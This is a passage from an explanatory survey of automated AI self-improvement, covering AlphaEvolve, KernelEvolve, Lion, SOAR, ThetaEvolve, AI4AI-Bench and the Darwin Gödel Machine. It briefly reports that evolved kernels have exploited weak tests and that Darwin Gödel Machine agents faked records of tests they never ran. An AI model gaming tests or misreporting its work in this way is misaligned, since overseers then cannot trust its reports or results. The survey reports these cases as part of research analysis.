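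The evolved code could not make the kernel compute the wrong product, because it only chose how to divide the work. Any division of the matrices gives the same result, apart from small rounding differences when the kernel adds numbers in a different order. The evaluator therefore only had to time the kernel, which would reveal any rule that made it slow or stopped it from running.

The evolved heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the expert-written rule did, and Google put it into production. Novikov and colleagues report that it cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%, and that the work took days instead of several months. In Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the comparison is with weeks, so the saving in engineering time is only a rough estimate.

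This gain comes from the tiling heuristic, which changes how data moves but leaves the arithmetic the same. It is separate from AlphaEvolve's most publicized result, a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Davis doubts that the matrix result has much practical value, because it uses complex multiplications even on real numbers, and these take more computation than real ones.

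### Why 23% became 1%

Speeding up one part of a process saves only a share of the time that part takes. If the kernel takes a fraction f of training time and becomes k times as fast, the saving is

f × (1 − 1/k)

This is Amdahl's law. We can solve it for f, but the answer depends on what "23% speedup" means. If the kernel does 23% more work per second, k = 1.23 and its running time falls by 18.7%. A 1% overall saving then implies that f = 1/18.7, or about 5.3%. If the kernel's running time itself fell by 23%, f = 1/23, or about 4.3%.

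| Kernel speed | Training time saved if f = 5.3% | Training time saved if f = 4.3% |
|---|---|---|
| With the evolved heuristic | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Twice the original | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Ten times the original | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Infinitely fast | 5.3% | 4.3% |

Even a kernel that took no time would save at most about 5% of training time. This estimate is rough because the published 1% is rounded. A true saving of 0.5% to 1.5% would put f between about 2% and 8%. The calculation also assumes that the whole saving came from this kernel and that the chip did no other useful work while the kernel ran.

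A second 23% speedup would save less, about 0.8% of the new training time on the first reading, because the kernel would already be a smaller part of the total. Larger savings have to come from other parts of training, each of which can also save only a limited amount.

A 1% saving is still worthwhile because, on a 100-day training run, a few days of automated search save a full day on a very large number of chips. But training Gemini more efficiently doesn't make it any better at proposing edits, and this result doesn't establish whether such savings compound.

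### Scheduling, circuits and attention

Novikov and colleagues report three other infrastructure jobs. In one, AlphaEvolve improved the rule that Borg, Google's system for managing its data centres, uses to place jobs on machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, and those processors are then stranded. The evolved rule scores each machine that has room for the job. If c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory, the score is

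−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favors the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they are not, so the rule prefers machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room. For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, it works out like this:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
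|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cores, 80 GB | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.0 |
| 4 cores, 64 GB | 0.50 | 0.125 | −4.9 |

The last machine would be left with 2 cores and 56 gigabytes, much of which might never find a use.

The loop tested its candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads, and engineers then checked the winner on recent workloads that the search had not seen. After they deployed it, measurements across the fleet matched the simulator's results. The rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that would otherwise be stranded. This is the best-supported of the four results, because Google confirmed it in live use, and by May 2025 the rule had been running for more than a year. As with tiling, the evolved code could do only limited harm, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. Google also considered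 deep reinforcement learning, but the evolved rule performed better, and engineers could read and debug it.

The second job was a circuit in the TPU's multiplication unit. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of its description in Verilog, the standard language for chip design, and removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked and put the change into an upcoming chip. However, later-stage design tools had independently found the same simplification, so the finished chip probably gained little from AlphaEvolve's version. AlphaEvolve did make the change earlier, in code that engineers read. The job also shows that AlphaEvolve can work in a language other than Python, which Davis had doubted, having seen no sign of it.

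The third job was attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word to the others. Google took a version for graphics chips that its compiler had already heavily optimized and let AlphaEvolve edit the compiler's output, which engineers normally read only for debugging. The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the steps before and after it 15% faster. Because the edits could have broken the calculation, the system compared every version with the original on random inputs. Such tests can miss rare failures, and evolved kernels elsewhere have exploited weak tests, but human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The speedup applied to a model already in use, so it does not affect how long Gemini takes to train.

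Davis finds the infrastructure results impressive but says Google published too little for anyone to judge them in depth. He asks how much human time each one took, how many attempts failed, and how much computing went into both the successes and the failures. The published gains show that AlphaEvolve can produce valuable results, but without those figures readers can't tell how often it does or how much human time and computing it needs.

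### From pilot projects to regular use

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon of the next generation. The system also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache (fast temporary storage), work that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, Google's large database, it cut the extra data written for each request by 20%.

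The same announcement credits AlphaEvolve with ideas for compilers that cut the storage software takes up by nearly 9%. That figure probably comes from work that Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) describe in much more detail in *Magellan*. They evolved the rule by which LLVM, a widely used compiler, decides whether to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code. Copying can make a program larger or smaller, depending on what the compiler can simplify afterwards. A separate check ensures that each replacement is legal, so here too a bad rule can't produce an incorrect program.

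The search began with a rule that never copied anything. After a day and a half, it had found a rule that made a large search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's hand-written rule did. Chen and colleagues then had the language model write only the rule's logic, leaving the numerical thresholds blank for an ordinary optimization program to fill in. With this change, the search reached a reduction of more than 5% in about five hours, and the share of invalid candidates fell from over 65% to 13%.

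The evolved rule reduced the size of more than ten production programs by an average of 8.79%. A neural network that Google was already using achieved 8.52%, only about 0.3 percentage points less. The rule's greater advantage may be that engineers can read and maintain its 143 lines of ordinary code, and that the compiler does not need a neural network inside it.

Making programs faster was much harder than making them smaller. Starting from an empty rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule after 60 rounds. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, starting from the same empty rule, only matched LLVM after 100 rounds, which took about a week. When Chen and colleagues instead started Gemini 3 Pro from the best rule Gemini 2.5 Pro had found, the result was 0.61% faster than LLVM. This third run also benefited from the computing already spent on the first, so its comparison with the second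 is unequal.

Google has since opened AlphaEvolve to outsiders, first in a private preview (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025) and from July 2026 as a product for any cloud customer. Customers provide the starting program and the evaluator, and run the tests on their own machines. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) includes an account from Klarna, a payments company, which used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The search went through nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to write kernels for Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD chips, and tested each candidate on the machine itself. These are success stories from a company selling the product, and they don't answer Davis's question about failed attempts.

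Besides AlphaEvolve, Google now has a separate set of agents, MaxKernel, for speeding up TPU kernels. MaxKernel made eight production kernels an average of 2.32 times as fast as the human-written versions, according to *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026).

### Evolved kernels at Meta

Meta runs a comparable system, KernelEvolve, mainly for the models that choose which ads people see. Meta needs many kernels because its data centres use chips from NVIDIA and AMD as well as its own MTIA chips. These chips arrange their fast memory differently, so a tile size that works well on one may work poorly on another. *KernelEvolve* (2025) estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for each kind of chip.

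KernelEvolve treats each version of a kernel as a point in a branching search and chooses which one to develop next. It can choose greedily, with an evolutionary algorithm, or with Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against neglected ones. A kernel's score is its speedup over a standard version, so one that runs twice as fast scores 2. A kernel that crashes or gives wrong answers scores 0, which stops the search from trading accuracy for speed as long as the accuracy test is sound. The language model also receives measurements of what is slowing a kernel down, such as waiting for memory. Public models weren't trained on information about MTIA, so for that chip the system searches Meta's internal manuals and adds the relevant parts to the prompt.

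The resulting kernels ran between 1.25 and 17 times as fast as the standard versions. Gains for whole models were smaller, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Meta's engineering post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that one advertising model on NVIDIA chips could handle over 60% more requests in the same time, and that another trained over 25% faster on MTIA. That means about 38% less time per request and 20% less training time. These reductions are far larger than AlphaEvolve's 1% for Gemini, but the comparison is weak evidence of which system is better, because KernelEvolve worked on different models and on more than one kernel.

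Speedups don't measure all of the value of these kernels. Advertising models prepare their data with more than 200 operations, and if even one lacks a kernel for MTIA, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers. In one case, using separate servers raised the delay for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. A mediocre kernel for a minor operation can therefore matter more than an excellent kernel for a major one, because it lets the whole model run on one kind of machine.

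KernelEvolve also changes its own search system in a way that AlphaEvolve's tiling job did not. It saves successful techniques in a library that later searches can consult, and Meta trains smaller models on the records of past searches. Meta says this lets later searches solve similar problems in fewer steps, but its post does not compare searches with and without the library. The faster kernels contribute little to this process, because most of them serve advertising models, which do not write kernels.

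## Evolving how a model learns: training algorithms and training on search results

A faster kernel runs the same training procedure in less time, but a better procedure could produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing, and every later training run could reuse that procedure. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that most of any compounding in self-improvement has to come from better procedures, because the chip limits how fast a kernel can run. An evolutionary loop can improve learning by evolving the training algorithm, or by keeping the algorithm fixed and training the model that writes the proposals on the results of the loop's own search.

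### AutoML-Zero: learning algorithms from random edits

Early work on evolving algorithms used nearly random mutations. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, wrote each learning algorithm as a program with three functions. Setup gives the variables their starting values, Predict computes an answer for an example, and Learn receives the correct answer and adjusts the variables. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

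Every program in the starting population was empty. Each cycle deleted the oldest program, picked about ten others at random, copied the best of them and usually mutated the copy. A mutation could add or remove a random instruction, change what an instruction read or wrote, or fill a whole function with random instructions.

Such a search needs a very large number of attempts. Even for fitting a simple linear relationship, only about one random program in 10 million beat a hand-written one. Evolution was five times as efficient as random sampling on this task. Real and colleagues used test tasks small enough for one processor core to get through 2,000 to 10,000 algorithms a second, and their main experiments ran 10,000 processes for five days. At those rates, one experiment could cover roughly 9 to 43 trillion algorithms, including many duplicates whose scores the system looked up.

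The programs the search found depended on how the evaluator posed the problem. In one test, fixed "teacher" networks supplied the correct answers. With a single teacher, the search copied the teacher's formula and wrote its weights directly into the program. With 100 different teachers, no single set of weights could work, so the search produced a small neural network with code for backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error.

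On tasks that involved distinguishing two kinds of image, 13 of 20 experiments produced an algorithm that beat a hand-designed two-layer network. The best algorithm scored 84.1% on the final test, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network, and also did better on three other image datasets. It transferred to larger inputs: the search used at most 256 numbers per image, and the final test used 3,072. But the instruction set could not express some techniques that strong image models rely on, so the gain applies only to small networks.

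The researchers also edited the resulting program a good deal by hand. They deleted and rearranged instructions to make it readable, and they had to repair settings that worked only by coincidence. For example, a program might set its learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to the product of two variables because that product happened to be a good value on the search tasks. It could be a bad value on other tasks, so a person had to find the line and replace it with a tunable number.

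### Lion: an optimizer that reached large training runs

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop to one part of learning, the optimizer. At each training step, the computer calculates a gradient, which measures how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. The search started with AdamW, the standard optimizer for most large models, rather than with empty programs.

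Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but tested only 20,000 to 30,000, because the rest were equivalent to programs it had already scored. A test took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips, and the whole effort used about 3,000 chip-days. Random sampling would not have been enough, since the best of more than 2 million random programs was still clearly worse than AdamW on a task that needed little compute.

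The winning program was cluttered. By the end of a search, about 70% of a typical program's statements had no effect on its output, and software could remove those automatically. Chen, Liang and colleagues then simplified the rest. One passage squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result. That always gives 1 or −1, so they replaced three statements with the sign function. They also dropped two operations that made no difference to quality and merged two running averages into one. The result is Lion:

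u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here g is the gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, w is the weights and η is the learning rate. The term λw pulls the weights towards zero, and β₁ and β₂ are normally 0.9 and 0.99. Because of the sign function, a combined gradient of 0.001 moves a weight as far as one of 5. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it doesn't keep the second running average that AdamW uses to scale each weight's step.

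The hard part was finding a program that still worked outside the small test tasks, since a full training run could be more than 10,000 times larger. In many searches, the score on the small tasks kept rising while performance on a task about 500 times larger began to fall. Chen, Liang and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times and then 100 times the original size, and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline.

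Lion transferred, though unevenly. In some image-recognition experiments it matched AdamW's results with as little as a fifth of the computing, and Google put it into a production model for search advertising. It trained language models with up to 731 million parameters up to twice as fast. In a larger test, with models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, those trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with the optimizer Adafactor, although the largest scored slightly higher on language-understanding tasks (61.7 against 61.3). *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, explains that a small test can mislead because its gradients and hardware limits may differ from those of a full-scale run. An optimizer found by a small-scale search therefore still needs testing across model sizes.

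### DiscoPOP: a language model proposes the loss

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and Holt, 2024) used a language model instead of random edits to search for a new loss function for preference training. A loss function is the formula that training tries to minimize. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, to teach a model to favor the better one. The researchers' system gave the language model the scores of earlier loss functions, and the language model wrote the code for a new one. The system then trained a model with the new loss function and included the resulting score in the next prompt.

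The best result, DiscoPOP, adaptively blends two known losses. If x is the margin by which the model favors the better answer, they are

logistic loss = log(1 + e⁻ˣ)

exponential loss = e⁻ˣ

When the model favors the right answer by 2, the logistic loss is 0.13 and the exponential loss is 0.14. When it favors the wrong answer by 2, they are 2.13 and 7.39, so the exponential loss penalizes large mistakes much more heavily. Lu and colleagues report that DiscoPOP outperformed existing methods and also worked on held-out tasks.

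As *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, DiscoPOP's search scored candidates directly on the final task, language-model training, so its result did not have to generalize as far as Lion did. That later work instead searched for a loss on simulated control tasks and then transferred it to language models.

Searches guided by language models can also succeed with far fewer candidates. Sakana AI, which helped develop DiscoPOP, says its later system ShinkaEvolve solved complex optimization problems with 150 samples. Lion's search tested more than a hundred times as many programs, and AutoML-Zero's may have covered trillions. Sakana AI also says ShinkaEvolve found a new loss for models that divide their work among many specialist sub-networks.

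The two tasks differ too much for these numbers to measure how much better a language model is as a mutation operator. AutoML-Zero had to build a whole learning algorithm from arithmetic, while DiscoPOP only had to find a loss function for an existing training method. Much of the reduction in search probably comes from what the language model had already learned in training, and a search that depends on that knowledge may also stay closer to known ideas.

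Much free-form code may not run or may be hard to check. *OPTScientist* (2026) instead has several agents write optimizers in a restricted language that rules out mismatched operations but still allows mechanisms well beyond adjusting AdamW's settings.

### Training a model on its own search

In all these searches, whatever produced the mutations stayed the same from start to finish. A system called SOAR changes it by training the proposing model on its own attempts. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, tested SOAR on ARC, a set of puzzles that show a few colored grids before and after some change. The model has to write a program that makes the same change to a new grid. One round works as follows:

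1. The model writes 3,000 programs for each puzzle and then makes 3,000 attempts to repair promising ones.
2. The system runs every program and records the grids it produces.
3. It replaces each puzzle's intended answers with the program's actual output. This makes a new puzzle that the program solves by definition.
4. It selects up to 50 programs per puzzle, half from the most accurate and half from the least accurate.
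5. It adjusts the model's weights so that the model becomes more likely to write each selected program when it sees the matching puzzle.

If a puzzle asks for a grid to be rotated and the model writes a program that mirrors it, the program is wrong for that puzzle but is a correct example of how to mirror a grid. The fifth step minimizes the loss −log P(program | puzzle), where P is the probability the model assigns to the program given the puzzle. Raising that probability from 1% to 10% cuts the loss from 4.6 to 2.3. The model also trains on successful repairs, so it practices fixing programs as well as writing them.

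Pourcel and colleagues compared the trained models with frozen ones that used the same search and the same 6,000 attempts per puzzle. The table gives the percentage of ARC test puzzles solved.

| Model | Frozen | Trained on its own search | Trained on all five models' searches | After further training on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
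| Qwen 32B | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen 72B | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral 123B | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

The last column comes from rounds in which the models had access to the test puzzles but not their answers. Every model improved at every stage, but for four of the five, pooling the searches added more than training on the model's own search. The 7B model gained 5.6 points from its own programs and another 13.1 from the pooled set, which included programs by much larger models. Most of the headline improvement therefore came from a group of models learning from one another. The gains shrank over successive rounds, and Pourcel and colleagues tested the method only on ARC.

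### From scores to weight updates

SOAR turns programs into training examples, whereas ThetaEvolve uses their scores directly for training. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) describe it as an extension of AlphaEvolve. At each step, ThetaEvolve draws 32 parent programs from its archive and has the model write 16 edits of each, and the evaluator scores all 512 edited programs. An edit that changes nothing gets −0.3, which discourages the model from copying a good parent, and one that gives an invalid solution gets −0.1.

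ThetaEvolve then applies GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA's designers used as a comparison. GRPO rates each edit against the other edits of the same parent:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where r is the edit's reward. Take a group of four edits with rewards of −0.3, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5. The mean is 1.6, and the values of A are about −1.7, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The weight update makes the model less likely to write the first edit and more likely to write the others, especially the last. The new programs go into the archive, and the updated model writes the next batch.

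One test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square while maximizing the sum of their radii. After 200 steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2.35 with training and 2.03 with its weights frozen. Even with three times as many steps, the frozen model reached only 2.10. But training did not always beat extra search. On a matrix problem, the frozen model with three times as many steps had a slightly higher average than the trained one (0.492 against 0.481), although the trained model's best run was better. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training changed the circle-packing average only in the fourth decimal place, because the frozen model was already close to the best known answer.

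Wang and colleagues also ran something close to the direct test of an improver. They froze the small model after 150 steps of training on the circle problem and tested it on other mathematical problems. On average it did significantly better than the original model, and it often did as well as a model trained on those problems. A control that rewarded the model only for properly formatted edits did not help, so the trained model had probably learned something about how to improve programs. This is better evidence than Promptbreeder's that an improver got better at improving, but it comes from one small model on a few related problems, and the checkpoint came from the best of the training runs.

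Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, started from the observation that a search needs only one excellent solution, whereas reinforcement learning usually aims for a good average. Their method, TTT-Discover, gives each attempt the weight

e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the group)

where R is the reward and β controls how strongly the formula favors the top attempts. The update encourages attempts with a weight above 1 and discourages those below it. Suppose three attempts earn 1, 2 and 3. An ordinary update discourages the first, ignores the second and encourages the third. With β = 2, the weights are 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60, so the new rule discourages the second attempt as well. The method also picks parents by the best result that came from them, not the average.

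A full run takes 50 steps of 512 attempts and costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On a kernel for an operation used in protein-structure prediction, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method while keeping the number of attempts the same:

| Version | Fastest kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Trained model, reusing past programs | 1,203 |
| Trained model with the ordinary average-reward update, reusing past programs | 1,986 |
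| Frozen model, reusing past programs | 2,061 |
| Trained model, always starting afresh | 5,274 |
| Frozen model, always starting afresh | 5,352 |

The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Training made almost no difference unless the search could build on earlier programs, and even then the ordinary update added little. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

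The fastest kernel also worked well on a type of chip that the search had not used, taking about half as long as the best human entry. The competition's organizers cautioned that this kernel's low-precision numbers could cause instability in full workloads. On a second kernel, TTT-Discover did no better than the top human entry, and on one mathematical inequality it fell short of AlphaEvolve's best result.

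TTT-Discover trains the model to find one solution to a single problem and is not designed to make it better at improving solutions to later problems. Training also takes more compute as models grow. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces this compute by training only a small guidance model, which suggests high-level changes, while the much larger model that writes the solutions stays unchanged.

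### Do agents change how models learn?

Some changes of this kind have reached production. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, 2026) describes Gemini-based agents that modify YouTube's recommendation models. One agent proposes changes and tests them against quick proxy metrics, and another takes those that pass and tests them on live traffic against slower business metrics. The agents found improvements to optimizers, model designs and reward functions, and several of their changes went live. The gains carried over from offline tests to a very large service, but they improved YouTube's recommendations rather than the Gemini models that proposed the changes.

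AI4AI-Bench examines what agents change when they are free to choose. Chi and colleagues gave agents ten research projects, each with its own method for training, combining or shrinking a model. An agent had four hours on one chip to improve the method. The benchmark then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator the agent could not access scored the resulting model. A score of 0.1 matches the project's original algorithm, and 1.0 is a perfect result.

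In August 2026, six AI systems at various settings averaged 0.166, and the best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Of 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the original algorithm or left no usable model. Chi and colleagues had a language model classify the changes in 263 submissions. In 141 of them, the agent only adjusted the run, for example by changing its length or learning rate or choosing which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, most often through its loss function. Those submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group.

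That difference doesn't prove that changing the algorithm caused the higher scores, since the stronger systems made such changes more often. The difference also depends partly on one task, a box-pushing puzzle on which several agents reached a perfect score. Without that task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. The agents that solved it replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated puzzles, labelled every step with the best move, and trained the model on the labels. This changes how the model learns, but it works only where a program can compute the best move.

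As reasoning effort increased from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Among the OpenAI systems, the typical number of tests an agent ran in its four hours rose from 4 to 16. This is far fewer than the 20,000 tests in the search that found Lion, but the agents chose each test with far more knowledge of the problem.

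Agents in other experiments have also tended to tune settings. Chi and colleagues cite a study of autoresearch, a setup in which an agent can freely rewrite a small training program. The agent's edits resembled a search over settings, and conventional tuning software outperformed the agent.

The AI4AI-Bench scores also don't measure transfer to large training runs. The models in the benchmark's ten projects have at most about 7 billion parameters, and the final run uses the same starting model as the agent's own experiments. A high score means that a change held up in a longer run, but a new algorithm would still need to be tested at progressively larger sizes, as Lion was.

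## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its own code

ThetaEvolve improved the model that writes its edits by training it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps the model fixed and changes the scaffold around it. Its candidates are coding agents, which use a language model to read, write and run code. Each agent produces a child by editing a copy of its own source code, so it also acts as a mutation operator. A better editing tool could therefore help an agent both solve benchmark tasks and make the next change to its own code.

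### One cycle

The archive starts with a single agent that Zhang and colleagues made deliberately simple. This agent has a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool can only show or overwrite a whole file, so the agent has to rewrite the whole file to change one line.

One cycle on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, works as follows:

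1. The outer program picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the attempted fix, the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
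4. The child tries 10 tasks. The outer program discards it if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code.
5. A working child tries 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it tries another 140.
6. The child joins the archive with its score, even if its parent scored higher.

The agent therefore implements a change that o1 specifies. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, but they see no fundamental reason an agent could not diagnose its own failures.

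Because o1 was shown the hidden tests, its proposals could have leaked answers into the agent's code. The prompt asked for improvements that would work on any project, and Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the logs and code changes by hand. They did find other kinds of cheating, including records of tests that an agent had never run.

### How the system picks a parent

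The outer program gives each agent i a probability of becoming the next parent:

pᵢ = sᵢhᵢ / (sum of sⱼhⱼ over all eligible agents)

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5)))

hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

Here α is the agent's benchmark score as a fraction, and n is the number of working children it already has. The factor s favors agents with higher scores, and h favors those with fewer working children. Every agent with a score below 1 is eligible.

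Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Score | Working children | s | h | Chance of selection | Chance if none had children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 22% | 61% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 58% | 33% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 20% | 6% |

At first, the program would pick the top scorer as the parent in about three out of five draws. Once that agent had nine working children, its chance would be close to the weakest agent's, and the program would pick the middle agent more often. Every agent always has some chance of being picked.

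Weaker agents can still be selected as parents because they may lead to better ones, as prompt D did in the toy example. For instance, a new tool may lower an agent's score until a later edit fixes the tool or adds instructions on when to use it.

Scores are also noisy. An agent that solves 30% of such tasks on average will often score 6 points higher or lower on a sample of 60. Some agents score below their parents only by chance, and the archive lets the search return to them.

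### What 80 iterations produced

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 iterations, creating one new agent in each. For SWE-bench Verified, the agents used Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to edit themselves and to work on tasks. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the starting agent scored 20.0% and the best agent scored 50.0%. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced by April 2025, scored 51.0% on the same tasks.

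Those tasks were a subset of 200, all from three Python projects and about three quarters from the web framework Django. The search had also used them to rank its top agents, so they were not a held-out test. A 30-point gain on 200 tasks is far too large to be luck, but its exact size is less certain.

The second benchmark, Polyglot, consists mostly of single-file programming exercises in several languages. The agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to do the exercises and still used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify their own code. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small set of tasks used to select agents during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The best agent still did far better than Aider, a popular coding agent that people had developed for over a year with Polyglot as a test.

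A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the money probably went to evaluation, since testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost about $5.

The better agents also cost more to run than the starting agent, partly because they try a task several times. Zhang and colleagues found that some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones, so spending alone doesn't explain the gains. But they did not compare the first and last agents at equal cost per task, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using the model more rather than using it better.

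A score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified is now far below the top scores. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard dated September 1, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and several other models above 95%, all using Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark. OpenAI created this version in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that some of the tests are flawed and that benchmark material has leaked into models' training data.

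Leaked answers are less of a problem for the DGM's result, because the starting agent and the final one used the same model and would both have benefited. The newer scores cast more doubt on the value of what the DGM found, because better models with a minimal scaffold have scored far higher than an older model did with an elaborate one. Zhang and colleagues accept that stronger models may make some scaffold engineering unnecessary on current coding benchmarks, but they expect harder tasks to keep needing components such as external memory and parallel attempts. Scaffolds may still matter on the old benchmark too. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly in February 2026 when the group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits all at once, so the scaffold may not explain the whole rise.

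### Six edits and two setbacks

The agent that scored 50.0% was six edits away from the starting agent. In order, the edits added:

1. A check that rejects a fix if it is empty or changes only test files, and then makes the agent try again.
2. An option to view a range of lines instead of a whole file.
3. A command that replaces one passage of text, instead of the command that overwrote the whole file. It refuses to act unless the passage occurs exactly once.
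4. A summary of the earlier conversation when it grows too long for the model.
5. Up to three candidate fixes per task, each run against the project's existing tests, with a further call to a model to choose the best.
6. A record of the previous attempts and their test results, which the model reads before it tries again.

These are sensible features that a human engineer might have added, and several depend on one another. For example, the sixth edit passes on the test results that the fifth began to collect.

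In the line leading to this agent, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. Both stayed in the archive, and each had a later descendant that scored higher than all of its predecessors. Agent 24 introduced the replacement command, so the first drop probably came with the retry check or the line-range view, and the second with the conversation summary or the multiple candidates. A loop that accepted only improvements would have discarded both agents and needed another route, which it might not have found.

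The search also tried different versions of the same idea. Agents 6 and 24 both gained a way to edit part of a file. Agent 6, which kept the old editing command and added settings for changing lines or words, scored 23.3%. Agent 24, which got the simple replacement command, scored 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how much implementation details matter, but the two agents also had different parents. Agent 24 could already view a range of lines, while agent 6's parent still had the original editing tool. Many later agents in the archive descend from agent 24.

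On Polyglot, the best agent gained similar features, including finer editing, an undo command and up to three attempts per exercise. An early edit made the agent count passed tests by looking for strings such as "ok" anywhere in the output, so it counted "not ok" as both a pass and a failure. A later edit made it read Python, JavaScript and Rust results test by test, and kept the old count as a fallback.

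### Do the changes transfer?

Edits that only exploit quirks of one model or benchmark should stop working elsewhere, so Zhang and colleagues tested the starting and final agents with different models and on different benchmarks.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
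| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | As in the Polyglot run | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | As in the SWE-bench run | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to another model and another benchmark. It gained 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than with the model used in the search. On Polyglot, it scored almost as high as the agent evolved on that benchmark, which reached 30.7%. Its better editing tools and repeated attempts evidently help with tasks other than fixing bugs in three Python projects.

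The scaffold evolved on Polyglot transferred much less. It added 16.5 points for o3-mini but only 1.3 and 1.2 points for the two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues count the Claude gains as evidence of generality too, but gains of about one point are too small to support that. They may be small because the Claude models already handled these short exercises well with simple tools, while o3-mini needed more help.

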